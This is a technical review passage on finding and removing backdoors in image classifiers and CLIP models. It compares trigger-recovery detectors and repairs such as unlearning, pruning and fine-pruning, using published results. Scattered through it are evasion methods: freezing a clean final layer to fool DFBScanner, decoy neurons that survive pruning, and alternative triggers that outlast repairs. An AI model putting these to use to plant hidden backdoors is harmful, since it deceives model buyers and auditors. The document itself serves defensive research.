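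The search may return a different trigger each time it starts from different random values. *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling* (Qiao, Yang and Li, 2019) repeated the search on a CIFAR-10 network with a 3 × 3 trigger and found a continuous range of patterns, many with a higher ASR than the attacker's trigger. The network had generalised from that trigger to a family of patterns, so a single recovered trigger may be very different from the original.

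Their method, the max-entropy staircase approximator or MESA, tries to recover the whole family. Nobody has examples of it to learn from, but the defender can test any candidate on the network. Qiao and colleagues therefore train a small generator network G, which turns random noise z into a trigger, to minimise

max(0, β − F(G(z))) − αH.

Here F is the probability that the backdoored network outputs the target class when an image carries the trigger, and H measures the variety of the triggers. The first term is zero once F reaches β, so making the trigger stronger has no further effect on it. The second term pushes the generator to spread its output over all the triggers that reach β. To estimate H, a second network measures how much information a trigger carries about the noise that produced it, which would be none if all noise produced the same trigger.

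The "staircase" comes from repeating this with several values of β. The triggers that score above 0.9 are a subset of those that score above 0.8, which are a subset of those that score above 0.5, so together the sets show how the score rises towards the strongest triggers. When the weight α was too small, the generator produced only a few different triggers, and when α was too large, it included many that didn't work.

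Qiao and colleagues tested MESA on every 3 × 3 pattern of black and white pixels. Counting rotations, mirror images and colour inversions as the same pattern reduces the 2⁹ = 512 possibilities to 51. They planted each of the 51 in a ResNet-18 at a poisoning rate of 1%, with the patch at a random position in each image, and reached an average ASR of 98.7%. MESA identified the target class every time. Its triggers had an average ASR above 94.3% for the true target and below 5.8% for every other class. No outlier test was necessary because the patch size was fixed at 3 × 3 pixels, so the search could not compensate for a missing backdoor by using a larger patch.

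They then retrained each network on images that carried recovered triggers but had correct labels. With triggers from the generator at β = 0.9, the ASR of the original trigger fell to 3.4% on average and 5.9% at worst. With a single recovered trigger, it ended between 2.4% and 51.4%, depending on the pattern and the run. Retraining with the attacker's real trigger, which a defender would not have, gave 2.4%. The single-trigger search was a simplified version that adjusted only the colours of a 3 × 3 patch, so the comparison shows the risk of relying on one trigger but doesn't measure Neural Cleanse as a whole.

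The generator's output also showed that one network, trained with a small checkerboard trigger, had learned to respond to the checkerboard, its inverse and some patterns in between. A single recovered trigger could match only one of these patterns.

MESA gets these results using more information than Neural Cleanse needs. Qiao and colleagues gave it 8,000 clean images and the trigger's size and shape, which a defender facing a real attack would have to guess. They suggest adding a transparency value for each pixel so that one generator could cover every shape up to a maximum size, but they did not test this.

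## Recovering imperceptible triggers

Neural Cleanse penalizes large masks, so it is poorly suited to most faint triggers that cover the whole image and tends to return a few pixels with extreme values instead. In the tests in *CLIP-Inspector*, images with one attack's real trigger had an SSIM of 0.96, while images with the triggers that Neural Cleanse recovered averaged 0.76.

A simple remedy is to drop the mask and measure the size of the change. This suits a trigger that adds the same pattern to every image. If the attacker computes a separate trigger from each image, there is no single pattern to find, so the defender has to search the network's features instead of the pixels.

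### The smallest pattern that moves a class

Xiang and colleagues, who planted the chessboard trigger of 1.3 levels, also designed a detector for such patterns. The defender has the trained network and some clean labelled images, but not the training set. For each source class s and target class t, the defender looks for the pattern v that solves

minimise d(v), subject to f(clip(x + v)) = t for at least a share π of the images x from class s,

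where d is the L2 or L1 size of the pattern. Xiang and colleagues set π to 0.8. With ten classes there are 90 ordered pairs, and each gets its own search. If the attacker has poisoned only automobiles, a small pattern may turn automobiles into trucks without doing the same to every other class.

The search uses gradient descent to raise the average probability of class t over the images from class s. It does not maximise the count of misclassified images, because gradient descent cannot work on a quantity that changes in whole-number jumps. The search starts from v = 0 and stops as soon as 80% of the images have changed class. Because v grows step by step from zero, stopping early keeps the pattern small without a size penalty, so the defender has no penalty weight to tune.

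### Testing whether one pattern is improbably small

Each of the 90 searches gives a pattern v of size d(v). Xiang and colleagues convert each size into r = 1/d(v), so an unusually small pattern has an unusually large r. They assume that the attack has one target class, so it can affect at most nine pairs. They set aside the nine largest values of r and fit a Gamma distribution, which has a long right tail, to the other 81.

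Some of the nine may be ordinary, however, so treating the 81 as a complete sample would cut off the upper tail and make ordinary large values look suspicious. The fit therefore accounts for the fact that the 81 values were all below the smallest of the nine.

Let G(r) be the probability that an untouched pair has a value of at most r. The probability that the largest of 90 such values would be at least as large as the one observed, r_max, is then

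p = 1 − G(r_max)⁹⁰.

The detector flags the network if p is below 0.05. If one untouched pair in 1,000 would reach r_max, then p = 1 − 0.999⁹⁰ = 0.086, and the detector doesn't flag the network. If only one in 10,000 would reach it, p is 0.009 and the detector does. The exponent is 90 because any of the 90 pairs could reach r_max by chance. The formula treats the 90 values as independent, which is only an approximation for searches on the same network.

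Xiang and colleagues tested both detectors on four groups of 25 CIFAR-10 networks, with 100 clean images per class. These are the results for the basic version of their method and for Neural Cleanse with its usual settings:

| Networks | Pairwise search | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|
| Four-pixel trigger, one source class: detected | 92% | 36% |
| Chessboard, one source class: detected | 92% | 16% |
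| Chessboard, nine source classes: detected | 100% | 100% |
| Clean: false alarms | 0% | 16% |

The pairwise search counted as correct only if it identified both the source and the target class, whereas Neural Cleanse had to identify only the target. Judged on the target alone, the pairwise search was correct for all 50 chessboard networks.

Neural Cleanse found every chessboard trigger that worked on all nine source classes, because a pattern this faint needs only a small mask. Its failures evidently came from backdoors with a single source class, and searching each pair of source and target classes separately removes this problem. The statistical test also matters. When Xiang and colleagues fitted the Gamma distribution to all 90 values, including any from the backdoor, their detection rates fell to between 44% and 52%.

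The recovered pattern can also show what the attacker added. One of the patterns recovered from the chessboard networks was clearly a chessboard when magnified 30 times. For a four-pixel trigger, the search mainly changed the area around one of the four pixels, which was apparently enough to activate the backdoor.

In another 25 networks, Xiang and colleagues made the chessboard six times as strong, with an L2 size of 1.2. The search again recovered chessboards, but with a size of about 0.10, compared with an average of about 1.24 for the patterns it found for untouched pairs. The defender therefore learns the trigger's shape but not its strength. The detector caught all 25 networks, even though the attacker's trigger was about as large as the patterns for untouched pairs, because the networks also responded to a much weaker version of the trigger.

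Ten clean images per class were enough to detect more than 80% of the four-pixel backdoors, and using more than 25 helped little. Searching all 90 pairs took 698 seconds on average, compared with 912 seconds for Neural Cleanse on the same type of machine. But the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of classes, so a traffic-sign network with 43 classes has 1,806 pairs.

### Using the pattern to clean a training set

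A defender who trains the network has the poisoned images but may have no images known to be clean. *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2020) adapted the search to this situation. The defender trains a network on the suspect data, backdoor included, and then uses the network to find the poisoned images.

The method relies on the fact that an added pattern can be subtracted again. Suppose the attacker has added v to some trucks and labelled them "frog". Subtracting v from one of these images gives back an ordinary truck, and the network will call it a truck. Subtracting v from a real frog changes almost nothing, and the network still calls it a frog. For each pair of classes, the search therefore maximises

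mean of log(1 − p(t | x − v)) over images labelled t + mean of log p(t | x + v) over images labelled s.

The first term rises when subtracting v moves images out of class t, which a small pattern can do only to poisoned images. The second rises when adding v moves images of class s into class t. The search again starts from zero and stops when 95% of the images labelled s have moved to t.

The test differs slightly from the earlier one. For each possible target class, it leaves out the nine values that belong to that class, fits the Gamma distribution to the other 81, and computes how improbable the largest of the nine is. It then adjusts the smallest of the ten resulting probabilities, p_min, for having tested ten classes, which gives a final value of 1 − (1 − p_min)¹⁰. If this is below 0.05, the defender takes the class with the smallest probability as the target. The defender then subtracts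 the recovered pattern from every image with that label, discards those that the network now puts in another class, and retrains on the rest.

Xiang and colleagues tried 18 attacks on CIFAR-10, pairing each of six faint patterns with one, three and nine source classes. Each attack added between 500 and 600 poisoned images. This time they rounded pixel values to whole levels, which removes a doubt about their earlier experiments. The two patterns that covered the whole image changed no pixel value by more than 2 or 3 levels, and still had an attack success rate of at least 91%.

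A wide and a narrow ResNet were trained on each poisoned set. The method detected all 36 attacks and identified the correct target class each time, with one false alarm in 12 clean runs. It removed between 83% and 100% of the poisoned images, along with up to 21% of the clean images in the target class. After retraining, the attack success rate was at most 4.9%, and accuracy on clean images had not fallen.

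Methods that look for clusters in the features were less consistent. Xiang and colleagues tested the spectral signature method of Tran and colleagues, supplying the target class and allowing the removal of 1,000 images. On the wide network it usually found more than 90% of the poisoned images, but on the narrow one it found as few as 17%. Subtracting a pattern does not depend on how neatly a network separates its features, but it requires that the attacker added the same pattern to each image, because no single subtraction undoes a warp or restores rounded colours.

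### Triggers that agree only inside the network

A trigger that changes different pixels in every image must still make the network give the same answer, so its effects must become similar somewhere in the network. In their post-training study, Xiang and colleagues added the pattern v to the output of the first convolutional layer instead of to the image. This version detected 88%, 100% and 100% of the networks in the three backdoored groups, with no false alarms. It also identified a backdoor that multiplied half of the pixel values by 1.02, so that the size of the change depended on each pixel's brightness.

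Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, went much deeper into the network with a method called FeatureRE. They split the network at its last convolutional layer into A, which turns an image into features, and B, which turns the features into an answer. Imagine that A produces three numbers, for wheels, fur and the trigger. A triggered truck might give (9, 1, 10) and a triggered cat (1, 8, 10). They differ in the first two numbers but share the third, and all points with a third number of 10 form a plane. In general, the triggered images lie near the set

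H = {a : ma = mt},

where a is a list of features, the mask m picks out a few of them, and t holds their common values. The remaining features can take any value. Wang and colleagues call H a hyperplane, although strictly that is true only if m fixes a single number. They plotted the features of CIFAR-10 networks with six different backdoors and found that most triggered images had similar values on the neurons most relevant to the backdoor, while clean images did not.

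The search trains an image-to-image network F, which plays the part of the attacker's trigger function, together with the mask m. It minimises

L(B((1 − m)a + mt), target class),

where a now stands for the features of a clean image and t for the average masked features of the transformed images F(x). In other words, it overwrites a few features of a clean image and checks whether B then gives the target class. Three limits keep the answer realistic. F(x) must stay close to x, the masked features must vary little from one transformed image to another, and the mask may cover at most 5% of the features. The limit on variation is the hyperplane constraint, and distinguishes FeatureRE from a search that merely looks for some transformation that works.

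FeatureRE flags a model if overwriting the features succeeds on more than 80% of images. It doesn't compare classes, so it can also handle all-to-all attacks. It detected nine of ten of these attacks on CIFAR-10.

With ten clean images per class, FeatureRE detected nine of ten WaNet backdoors on MNIST, with one false alarm among ten clean networks. On CIFAR-10, it detected 18 of 20 ResNet-18 networks backdoored with WaNet and 19 of 20 backdoored with the input-aware attack, in which a generator computes a new trigger for each image. Each test had one false alarm among 20 clean networks. Four older detectors found between 3 and 11 of the WaNet backdoors and between 2 and 4 of the input-aware ones. An attacker who knew the method could train the network to mix trigger features with ordinary ones. This cut FeatureRE's detection accuracy from 98% to 65%, but also lowered the network's accuracy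 on clean images from 94.3% to 87.4%.

FeatureRE did much worse in a larger test. In *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran it on 180 backdoored CIFAR-10 networks that covered six architectures and ten attacks. FeatureRE detected 27% of them and raised false alarms on 14% of the clean networks. Neural Cleanse detected 53%, with false alarms on 18%. On MNIST, where the only attack was BadNets, FeatureRE detected 75% and Neural Cleanse 100%. Yu and colleagues were promoting a rival detector, but their tests were far more varied than those of Wang and colleagues, whose main CIFAR-10 results come from ResNet-18. FeatureRE's original detection rates are therefore not a reliable guide to its performance on other networks and attacks.

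### Learning where to look

FeatureRE limits the change to the image by its average squared difference, whatever kind of trigger made it. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, point out that many complicated triggers are simple once the image has been expressed in the right form. They define a triggered image as

T(x) = φ⁻¹((1 − m)φ(x) + mt),

where φ converts the image into another representation and φ⁻¹ converts it back. If φ leaves the image as it is, this is the formula that Neural Cleanse uses. Other choices of φ can describe photo filters, warps or colour rounding.

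The defender doesn't know which representation the attacker used, so UNICORN learns it. It uses one neural network, P, to approximate φ and another, Q, to approximate φ⁻¹. The search adjusts both networks along with the mask and the pattern. It requires Q(P(x)) to be close to x, the mask to be small in the new representation, and the triggered image to have a high SSIM with the original.

These conditions alone would still allow a transformation that causes misclassification without using the backdoor. UNICORN therefore adds a test that combines a small part of the features (10% by default) from a triggered image with the rest from a different, clean image. The network should still predict the target class, because a working backdoor overrides whatever else is in the picture.

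Wang and colleagues tested UNICORN on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with nine networks and eight attacks, including WaNet and colour rounding. The recovered triggers had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 95.6%. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* cites this figure as evidence that the method is general. The figure shows that the learned transformations work on backdoored networks, but it doesn't measure how often the search would find an equally successful transformation for a clean network, as Neural Cleanse did for clean CLIP models.

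### Separating the ordinary features first

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features*, start from the opposite end. Their method, BTI-DBF, first identifies the features that the network uses for its ordinary task, and treats the remainder as the likely home of the backdoor. *BAN* (2024) writes the first step as

minimise L(B(mA(x)), y) − L(B((1 − m)A(x)), y),

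where y is the true class of a clean image. The features that m keeps should be enough to classify the image correctly, and those it leaves out should be of no use for this. The second step looks for a change to the image that moves the left-out features as far as possible while barely moving the kept ones. Neither step refers to a target class, so the defender doesn't have to repeat the search for every class. The target shows up afterwards, as the class to which the network sends the altered images.

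The first step can go wrong because nothing limits how many features the mask keeps. Keeping more features makes clean images easier to classify, and *BAN* found that this can drive the mask towards keeping all of them, which leaves no features in which to look for the backdoor. *BAN* replaced the step with its own way of separating the features and reported that this solved the problem.

BTI-DBF has also performed poorly on faint patterns that cover the whole image. In *REFINE* (2025), it recovered the BadNets patch well, but for Blend it returned a pattern very different from the real one. Yang and colleagues tried it on their checkerboard, with 5% of the clean data. On CIFAR-10, the network classified the altered images almost evenly across the ten classes, so the search had found neither the trigger nor the target. They suggest that BTI-DBF needs the trigger and the image content to be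 in different places, but the checkerboard overlaps the content everywhere. The critics all had a defence or an attack of their own to promote, but the checkerboard result is hard to dismiss because a working trigger would have sent most images to one class.

### A bounded search on unrelated images

*CLIP-Inspector* returns to a single added pattern but limits it in advance, for every class, to a change of at most 4/255 per pixel value. It then measures how well the best pattern within that limit works for each class. It is designed for CLIP models that a hired trainer has adapted by adding a small network, without changing CLIP's own weights.

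For each class c, the search looks for the pattern δ that maximises the average of

l_c(x + δ) − max l_k(x + δ), with |δᵢ| ≤ 4/255,

where l_k is the model's score for class k and the maximum runs over all classes other than c. Only the strongest competitor counts, so the search doesn't waste effort on classes that are already far behind. It needs 1,000 unlabelled images, none of which has to show any of the model's classes, and makes one pass of about 32 steps.

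A backdoored class should have a high ASR and a low loss. *CLIP-Inspector* measures how many standard deviations each class's ASR and loss are from the average, then subtracts the loss value from the ASR value to get the class's score. It flags the model if the highest score is at least two standard deviations above the mean score. In tests with one attack, the recovered pattern had an average ASR of 91% for the true target and less than 5% for other classes.

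The search correctly classified 47 of 50 models, 40 of them backdoored. The tests covered ten datasets, but not MNIST or CIFAR-10. All three mistakes were on datasets whose classes the model had trouble telling apart. Scanning 50 classes took less than an hour on a powerful graphics processor, compared with six hours for Neural Cleanse.

The search's limit of 4/255 matched the main attack's, and a defender could not count on such a match in practice. However, the search also found the target class in all ten models backdoored with Blend and in eight of the ten backdoored with WaNet. An added pattern can't reproduce a warp, so those eight models must also have responded to changes other than WaNet's warp.

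This tendency to respond to more than the exact trigger helps most searches. The *TrojAI Final Report* notes that a backdoored model's output often changes slowly around triggered images, which makes the trigger easier to find by gradient descent. An attacker can try to prevent this by training on correctly labelled images that carry slightly altered copies of the trigger. When *CLIP-Inspector* tested this, the attack's success rate dropped from 98% to 64%, and the paper's search method still reliably detected the backdoor.

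### Detection from the last layer alone

A defender who only wants to know whether a model has a backdoor may not need to recover the trigger. DFBScanner, the detector that Yu and colleagues propose, looks only at the final layer, where the score for class k is

z_k = w_k · a + b_k.

Here a is the list of features, w_k the weights for class k and b_k the bias, a constant. Training on poisoned images raises the score of the target class t by changing w_t, b_t or both. The trigger and the architecture determine which of them changes and how. DFBScanner therefore uses 62 measures, such as the average weight, the length of w_k, the bias and how much w_k differs from the weights of other classes. It combines the most useful ones into a score for each class and compares the model's set of scores with the average for clean models. If the two differ too much, it flags the model and identifies the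 class with the highest score as the target.

DFBScanner takes about a millisecond per model on an ordinary processor and requires no images. It found all 20 MNIST backdoors without a false alarm. On CIFAR-10, it found 90% of 600 backdoors and wrongly flagged 7% of 126 clean networks. The detection rate was 100% for ResNet-18 but 66% for a small convolutional network.

The millisecond figure does not include preparation, in which Yu and colleagues trained 160 clean and 864 backdoored networks to choose the measures and thresholds. They also tried the detector without these reference models, by mixing a few backdoored networks into a larger collection of clean ones and looking for outliers. On CIFAR-10 they found 35 of 36 backdoored networks this way, with at most one false alarm per trial. However, a defender with a single model has no such collection.

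An attacker who controls the training can also easily evade the detector by taking the final layer from a clean network and keeping it fixed while training the backdoor into the earlier layers. This reduced the detection rate on CIFAR-10 to 12%, but it also reduced the backdoor's ASR by about 9 percentage points.

### What each method assumes, needs and costs

The running times below come from different machines and are only a rough guide.

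| Method | Assumption about the backdoor | What the defender needs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise search, finished model | A small added pattern and one target class | Weights; at least 10 to 25 clean images per class | 90 searches for ten classes, about 12 minutes |
| Pairwise search, training set | The same, and subtracting the pattern undoes it | The training data, but no clean images | 90 searches and two rounds of training |
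| FeatureRE | The trigger gives a few features the same values in every image | Weights; 10 clean images per class | About 6 minutes on CIFAR-10, 14 hours with 200 classes |
| UNICORN | A small change in some reversible representation | Weights; a small clean set | A search for each class that also trains two networks |
| BTI-DBF | Ordinary and backdoor features are separable | Weights; 5% of the clean data in the checkerboard test | One search for all classes |
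| CLIP-Inspector | An added pattern within 4/255 works | Weights; 1,000 unlabelled, unrelated images | Under an hour for 50 classes |
| DFBScanner | The backdoor leaves marks in the final layer | Final-layer weights; reference models | About 1 millisecond after preparation |

For a trainer who suspects a faint added pattern, the 2020 pairwise method has the best evidence on CIFAR-10, because it was tested from detection through to a retrained network. The choice is harder for a buyer who knows nothing about the trigger. FeatureRE and UNICORN can describe many more triggers than a pairwise search, but the low detection rates in the 2026 comparison are a reason not to trust a clean result from FeatureRE alone. DFBScanner is fast enough for a website that hosts thousands of models, but it recovers no trigger, so repairing a flagged model by unlearning still requires one of the slower searches.

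## Removing a backdoor once its trigger has been recovered

A defender who finds a backdoor can discard the model, but a buyer who lacks the data or money to train another may have to repair it. Wang and colleagues tried three uses for the triggers that Neural Cleanse recovers: rejecting images that contain the trigger, switching off the neurons it activates, and retraining the model to ignore it. All three require access to the network's inner workings and some clean images, and retraining also requires correct labels for those images.

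### Filtering images and pruning neurons

The recovered trigger often looks different from the real one, so a filter that looked for its pixels could miss triggered images. Wang and colleagues therefore filtered images by neuron activity. They took the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that reacted most to the recovered trigger, and rejected any image that raised their average activity above a threshold. With the threshold set to reject 5% of clean images, the filter missed less than 1.7% of triggered images in the four networks backdoored with white squares. In the two Trojan Attack networks, it missed 4.3% and 28.5%. They suspect these rates were higher because the recovered and real triggers affected the neurons differently. The backdoor's neurons were on average only about half as active with the recovered trigger as with the real one.

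Pruning sets a neuron's output permanently to zero. The defender starts with the neurons that react most to the recovered trigger and continues until that trigger stops working. In the traffic-sign network, pruning 30% of the second-to-last layer brought the ASR close to zero but lowered clean accuracy by 5.1 percentage points. The top 1% of neurons could set off the backdoor by themselves, but pruning only those left others that could do the same. In the network for 1,283 faces, the second-to-last layer had only 160 neurons, many of them used for both clean classification and the backdoor, and pruning it lowered clean accuracy from 97.6% to 81.4%. Pruning worked better in the last convolutional layer, where removing at most 8% of the neurons brought the ASR below 1% in all four networks and lowered clean accuracy by less than 0.8 points.

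Pruning works badly when the recovered trigger is a poor match for the attacker's. In one Trojan Attack network, pruning 30% of the neurons reduced the recovered trigger's success rate to 10.1%, but the attacker's trigger still worked on 87.3% of images. A defender who could test only with the recovered trigger would have thought the repair had nearly succeeded.

### Unlearning step by step

Unlearning reverses the poisoning. Wang and colleagues did it as follows:

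1. Take a clean sample one tenth the size of the training set, which for MNIST is 6,000 images.
2. Add the recovered trigger to 20% of the sample (1,200 images) and keep the correct labels.
3. Train the backdoored network on the whole sample for one pass.

To see why this works, suppose again that the backdoor adds a · s(x) to the raw score for frog, where s(x) is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if not. Suppose the model gives a truck image with the trigger a frog probability of 0.99. If the image is labeled "truck", its loss is at least 4.6 and the slope of the loss with respect to a is 0.99, so training lowers a. On a clean image, s(x) is zero, so the slope is zero and a does not change. Retraining on clean images alone may therefore leave the backdoor almost intact.

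The results fit this explanation for the four networks with white-square triggers. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then the ASR of the attacker's real trigger, in percent:

| Network | Before repair | Unlearning, recovered trigger | Unlearning, real trigger | Clean images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.5 / 99.9 | 97.7 / 0.6 | 97.8 / 0.3 | 97.4 / 93.4 |
| Traffic signs | 96.5 / 97.4 | 92.9 / 0.1 | 90.1 / 0.2 | 92.0 / 95.7 |
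| Faces, 1,283 people | 97.5 / 97.2 | 97.9 / 6.7 | 97.9 / 0.0 | 97.8 / 95.1 |
| Faces, 65 people | 95.7 / 97.0 | 97.4 / 6.1 | 97.4 / 1.4 | 97.7 / 93.3 |
| Trojan Attack, square | 70.8 / 99.9 | 79.2 / 3.7 | 79.6 / 0.0 | 79.5 / 10.9 |
| Trojan Attack, watermark | 71.4 / 97.6 | 78.8 / 0.0 | 79.6 / 0.0 | 79.5 / 0.0 |

(For the 65 faces, Wang and colleagues used the full training set because it was so small.)

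The largest loss of clean accuracy was 3.6 points, on traffic signs. Retraining on clean images alone lowered accuracy there by 4.5 points, so the loss probably came from the short retraining on a small sample rather than from the triggered images. The 0.8-point loss on MNIST probably has the same cause. Unlearning the triggers of wrongly flagged classes lowered accuracy by less than 1 point in the two networks where Wang and colleagues tried it.

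### When an imperfect copy is good enough

A recovered trigger can help remove a backdoor even if it looks different from the attacker's, as long as it produces the same signal inside the network. If a copy with missing pixels produces a signal of s(x) = 0.7 instead of 1, each training image causes a smaller reduction in a, the weight the network gives that signal. But a still falls, which also makes the attacker's trigger less effective.

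The repair fails if the real trigger also activates a feature that the copy doesn't. Suppose the frog score contains a · s(x) + b · r(x), and the copy activates only r. Training then lowers b but leaves a unchanged. This may be why Qiao and colleagues found unlearning a single recovered trigger much less reliable than unlearning a family of them.

The Trojan Attack networks provide little evidence that a weak copy of the trigger is enough for unlearning. Unlearning with recovered triggers repaired these networks, even though those triggers activated the backdoor's neurons less strongly than the real ones did. But training on clean images alone removed the watermark backdoor completely and most of the square one, so little of the repair can be attributed to the recovered triggers.

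### Other triggers for the same backdoor

Unlearning the attacker's exact trigger may still leave other inputs that activate the backdoor. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, found such inputs without knowing the trigger or having the training data. They made a backdoored classifier harder to mislead by adding noise to many copies of each input, removing the noise with another network, and taking the most common answer. When they altered images enough to mislead this version, the changes often contained conspicuous patches of colour. A person picked out these patches, or made new ones in the same colours, and pasted them onto other images. Some worked as well as the attacker's trigger or better, while the same procedure failed on clean classifiers.

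In March 2026, Abad and colleagues extended the idea to Blend, WaNet and the input-aware attack in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*. They write the classifier as f(x) = g(φ(x)), where φ computes the features and g turns them into an answer. An alternative trigger is any transformation T′ that differs from the attacker's T in the image but for which

P[g(φ(T′(x))) = t] is large.

It should also lead to the same "backdoor region" of feature space. However, this region is defined as all features that g assigns to t, including those of genuine target-class images. An ordinary adversarial example aimed at the target class would therefore meet the definition.

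To tie the search more closely to the backdoor, Abad and colleagues compute a backdoor direction d, which is the mean features of triggered images minus the mean features of clean ones, scaled to length 1. They argue that the trigger shifts most images roughly along d, and that the final layer gives a shift along d a large weight in the target class's score. Any other input change that causes a similar shift should therefore have a similar effect. Many such changes should exist, because the network reduces 3,072 pixel values to 512 features. If this mapping were linear, at least 2,560 independent pixel changes would have no effect on the features, and adding any of them to the trigger would give another trigger. They call their argument a proof, but they state no theorem, and the argument relies partly on measurements. In one, they moved the features of 100 CIFAR-10 images along d. The average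 probability of the target class rose from about 7% to 90% at six tenths of the trigger's own shift, and to almost 100% at the full shift.

Their feature-guided attack looks for a separate change to each image. It maximises

log p(t | x′) + β φ(x′) · d, with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every i,

where x′ is the altered image and β sets how much the direction counts. With ε = 32/255, it succeeded on 92% to 100% of images in the four backdoored CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 networks.

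They then repaired the networks. Unlearning with the attacker's real trigger, for five passes, brought its ASR close to chance for every attack except the input-aware one, but newly computed alternative triggers often remained highly effective. They also tested BAN, which retrains the network while disturbing its neurons and used 5% of the training data, and neural attention distillation (NAD), which retrains it to imitate a clean network. These are the ASRs on CIFAR-10 afterwards:

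| Attack | Real trigger after BAN | Alternative after BAN | Real trigger after NAD | Alternative after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11.7% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 63.4% |
| Blend | 9.4% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
| WaNet | 8.6% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Input-aware | 21.1% | 74.2% | 10.4% | 85.0% |

Unlearning with the alternative triggers did not help much. For BadNets, Blend and WaNet on CIFAR-10, the triggers used in retraining still succeeded on more than 95% of images. The rate dropped only in the input-aware ResNet-18, to 17.8%, and a new search with ε = 32/255 brought it back to 73.8%.

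These figures don't establish that the backdoor survived the repairs, because Abad and colleagues did not run the same search on clean networks. Ordinary networks are often easy to mislead with a change computed for each image. A standard adversarial attack that ignored the backdoor direction also reached 97% to 99% on the unrepaired BadNets, Blend and WaNet networks, with ε = 8/255. The feature-guided attack moved the features further along d than the standard attack, but it was designed to do so. Abad and colleagues say the strongest evidence would be a single alternative trigger that worked across many images and models. The patches that Sun and colleagues found come closer to this, since each worked on many images and the method failed on clean classifiers.

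*Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) describes a related attack on repaired traffic-sign networks, in which the attacker computes a further change and adds it to images that already carry the trigger. Against networks repaired with the paper's own method, this brought the attack success rate back to 50% or more in half of the cases tested.

Abad and colleagues call for defences that erase the backdoor direction from feature space instead of unlearning a single trigger, but they did not build one. BAN, an existing defence that works on features, did not stop their attack.

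### Repairs that need no trigger

Clean fine-tuning, which continues training on correctly labelled clean images, left the white-square backdoors almost intact in the tests by Wang and colleagues. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) had explained that this happens because backdoor neurons that stay inactive on clean images receive no updates. They therefore pruned the least active neurons first, stopped when accuracy on clean validation images fell too far, and then fine-tuned the rest. Both methods require the weights and clean images, but neither needs the trigger.

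On a speech-recognition network, fine-tuning alone reduced the attack success rate from 77% to 43.5%, while fine-pruning reduced it to 2% and lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. On a face-recognition network, both methods reduced the attack success rate to zero. Retraining on clean data failed on a similar task in the Neural Cleanse tests, but those tests retrained for only one pass, while Liu and colleagues used a different trigger and trained until the network stopped improving.

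An attacker can design a backdoor to survive pruning by removing the inactive neurons, training the backdoor into those that remain, and then putting the removed ones back as decoys. In a face recognition network, pruning alone stopped this backdoor only after clean accuracy had fallen below 23%. Fine-tuning did stop it, because clean images now activated the backdoor's neurons, so training could change them.

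Fine-pruning gives uneven results on newer attacks. In a comparison on Tiny ImageNet in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025), it left BadNets with an ASR of 99.9% but reduced the ASR of Blend, WaNet, the input-aware attack and LIRA to below 0.5%, with a loss of about 3 to 5 points of clean accuracy. The backdoors with faint triggers were easier to remove than the one with a visible patch, as Xu and Koffas's work on prominent neurons would suggest. By contrast, *Marksman Backdoor* (2022) reports that with its own learned, invisible triggers, clean accuracy fell faster than the ASR as more neurons were pruned. That test appears to have used pruning without fine-tuning, which may explain the difference.

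### Cleaning the image instead of the model

A customer who can only send images to someone else's model cannot prune or retrain it. *Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, September 2026) proposed TRIM for this case. TRIM needs no clean images and uses only the model's predictions, along with a general-purpose segmentation network that divides each image into regions. It ignores regions that cover more than a quarter of the image, since these probably show the main object or the background. It paints over each remaining region in turn, using the surrounding pixels, and marks the region as suspect if the model's prediction changes. It then paints over all the suspect regions together and takes the model's prediction for the resulting image.

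In five attacks on CIFAR-10, TRIM reduced the average ASR from 97.9% to 3.8%, and clean accuracy fell from 91.9% to 85.8%. The triggers measured 3 × 3 pixels, so even the result for a blended trigger is weak evidence about a pattern spread over the whole image. The input-aware attack kept an ASR of 16.3%, and Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy did not test warping triggers. TRIM can also miss a trigger if a stronger one in the same image keeps the model's answer unchanged. For large photographs, painting over one region with an image generator takes about six seconds, although TRIM stores the results for regions it has already checked. TRIM leaves the backdoor in the model, so every later image needs the same treatment.

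### What the TrojAI programme could not remove

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), the final report of the US TrojAI programme, describes removing a backdoor completely without harming normal performance as an unsolved scientific problem. Existing repairs can reduce the threat, but cannot guarantee that none of the backdoor remains.

The programme scored repairs by fidelity:

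fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × accuracy after / accuracy before.

A repair that cuts the attack success rate (ASR) from 100% to 10% and accuracy from 90% to 81% removes 90% of the ASR and keeps 90% of the accuracy, so it scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. For a clean model, the ASR factor counts as 1, so only lost accuracy lowers the score.

In the June 2024 round, on image classifiers, a simple method that pruned weights scored 0.52. It left an ASR of 24% and reduced accuracy to 71% on backdoored models and 51% on clean ones. The best method that Reese and colleagues list for this round left an ASR of 7%, with accuracies of 96% on backdoored models and 98% on clean ones. They give its fidelity as 0.94 in the text but 0.97 in a table, and the other figures fit 0.94 better. This method uses a second network to correct the classifier's internal activations for each image. It leaves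 the classifier's weights unchanged, so the backdoor is still there if someone uses the classifier alone. The defender also needs 300 reference images and a large collection of similar models to train the second network, which was trained here on 288 classifiers, half of them backdoored.

Among the methods that change the weights, Reese and colleagues consider Selective Amnesia promising. It trains the model on randomly labelled clean images until it forgets its ordinary task and the backdoor, then retrains it on the ordinary task with a small set of correct labels. The defender does not need the trigger. But fidelity measures only the response to the triggers the evaluators planted, so even a perfect score would not rule out an alternative trigger.

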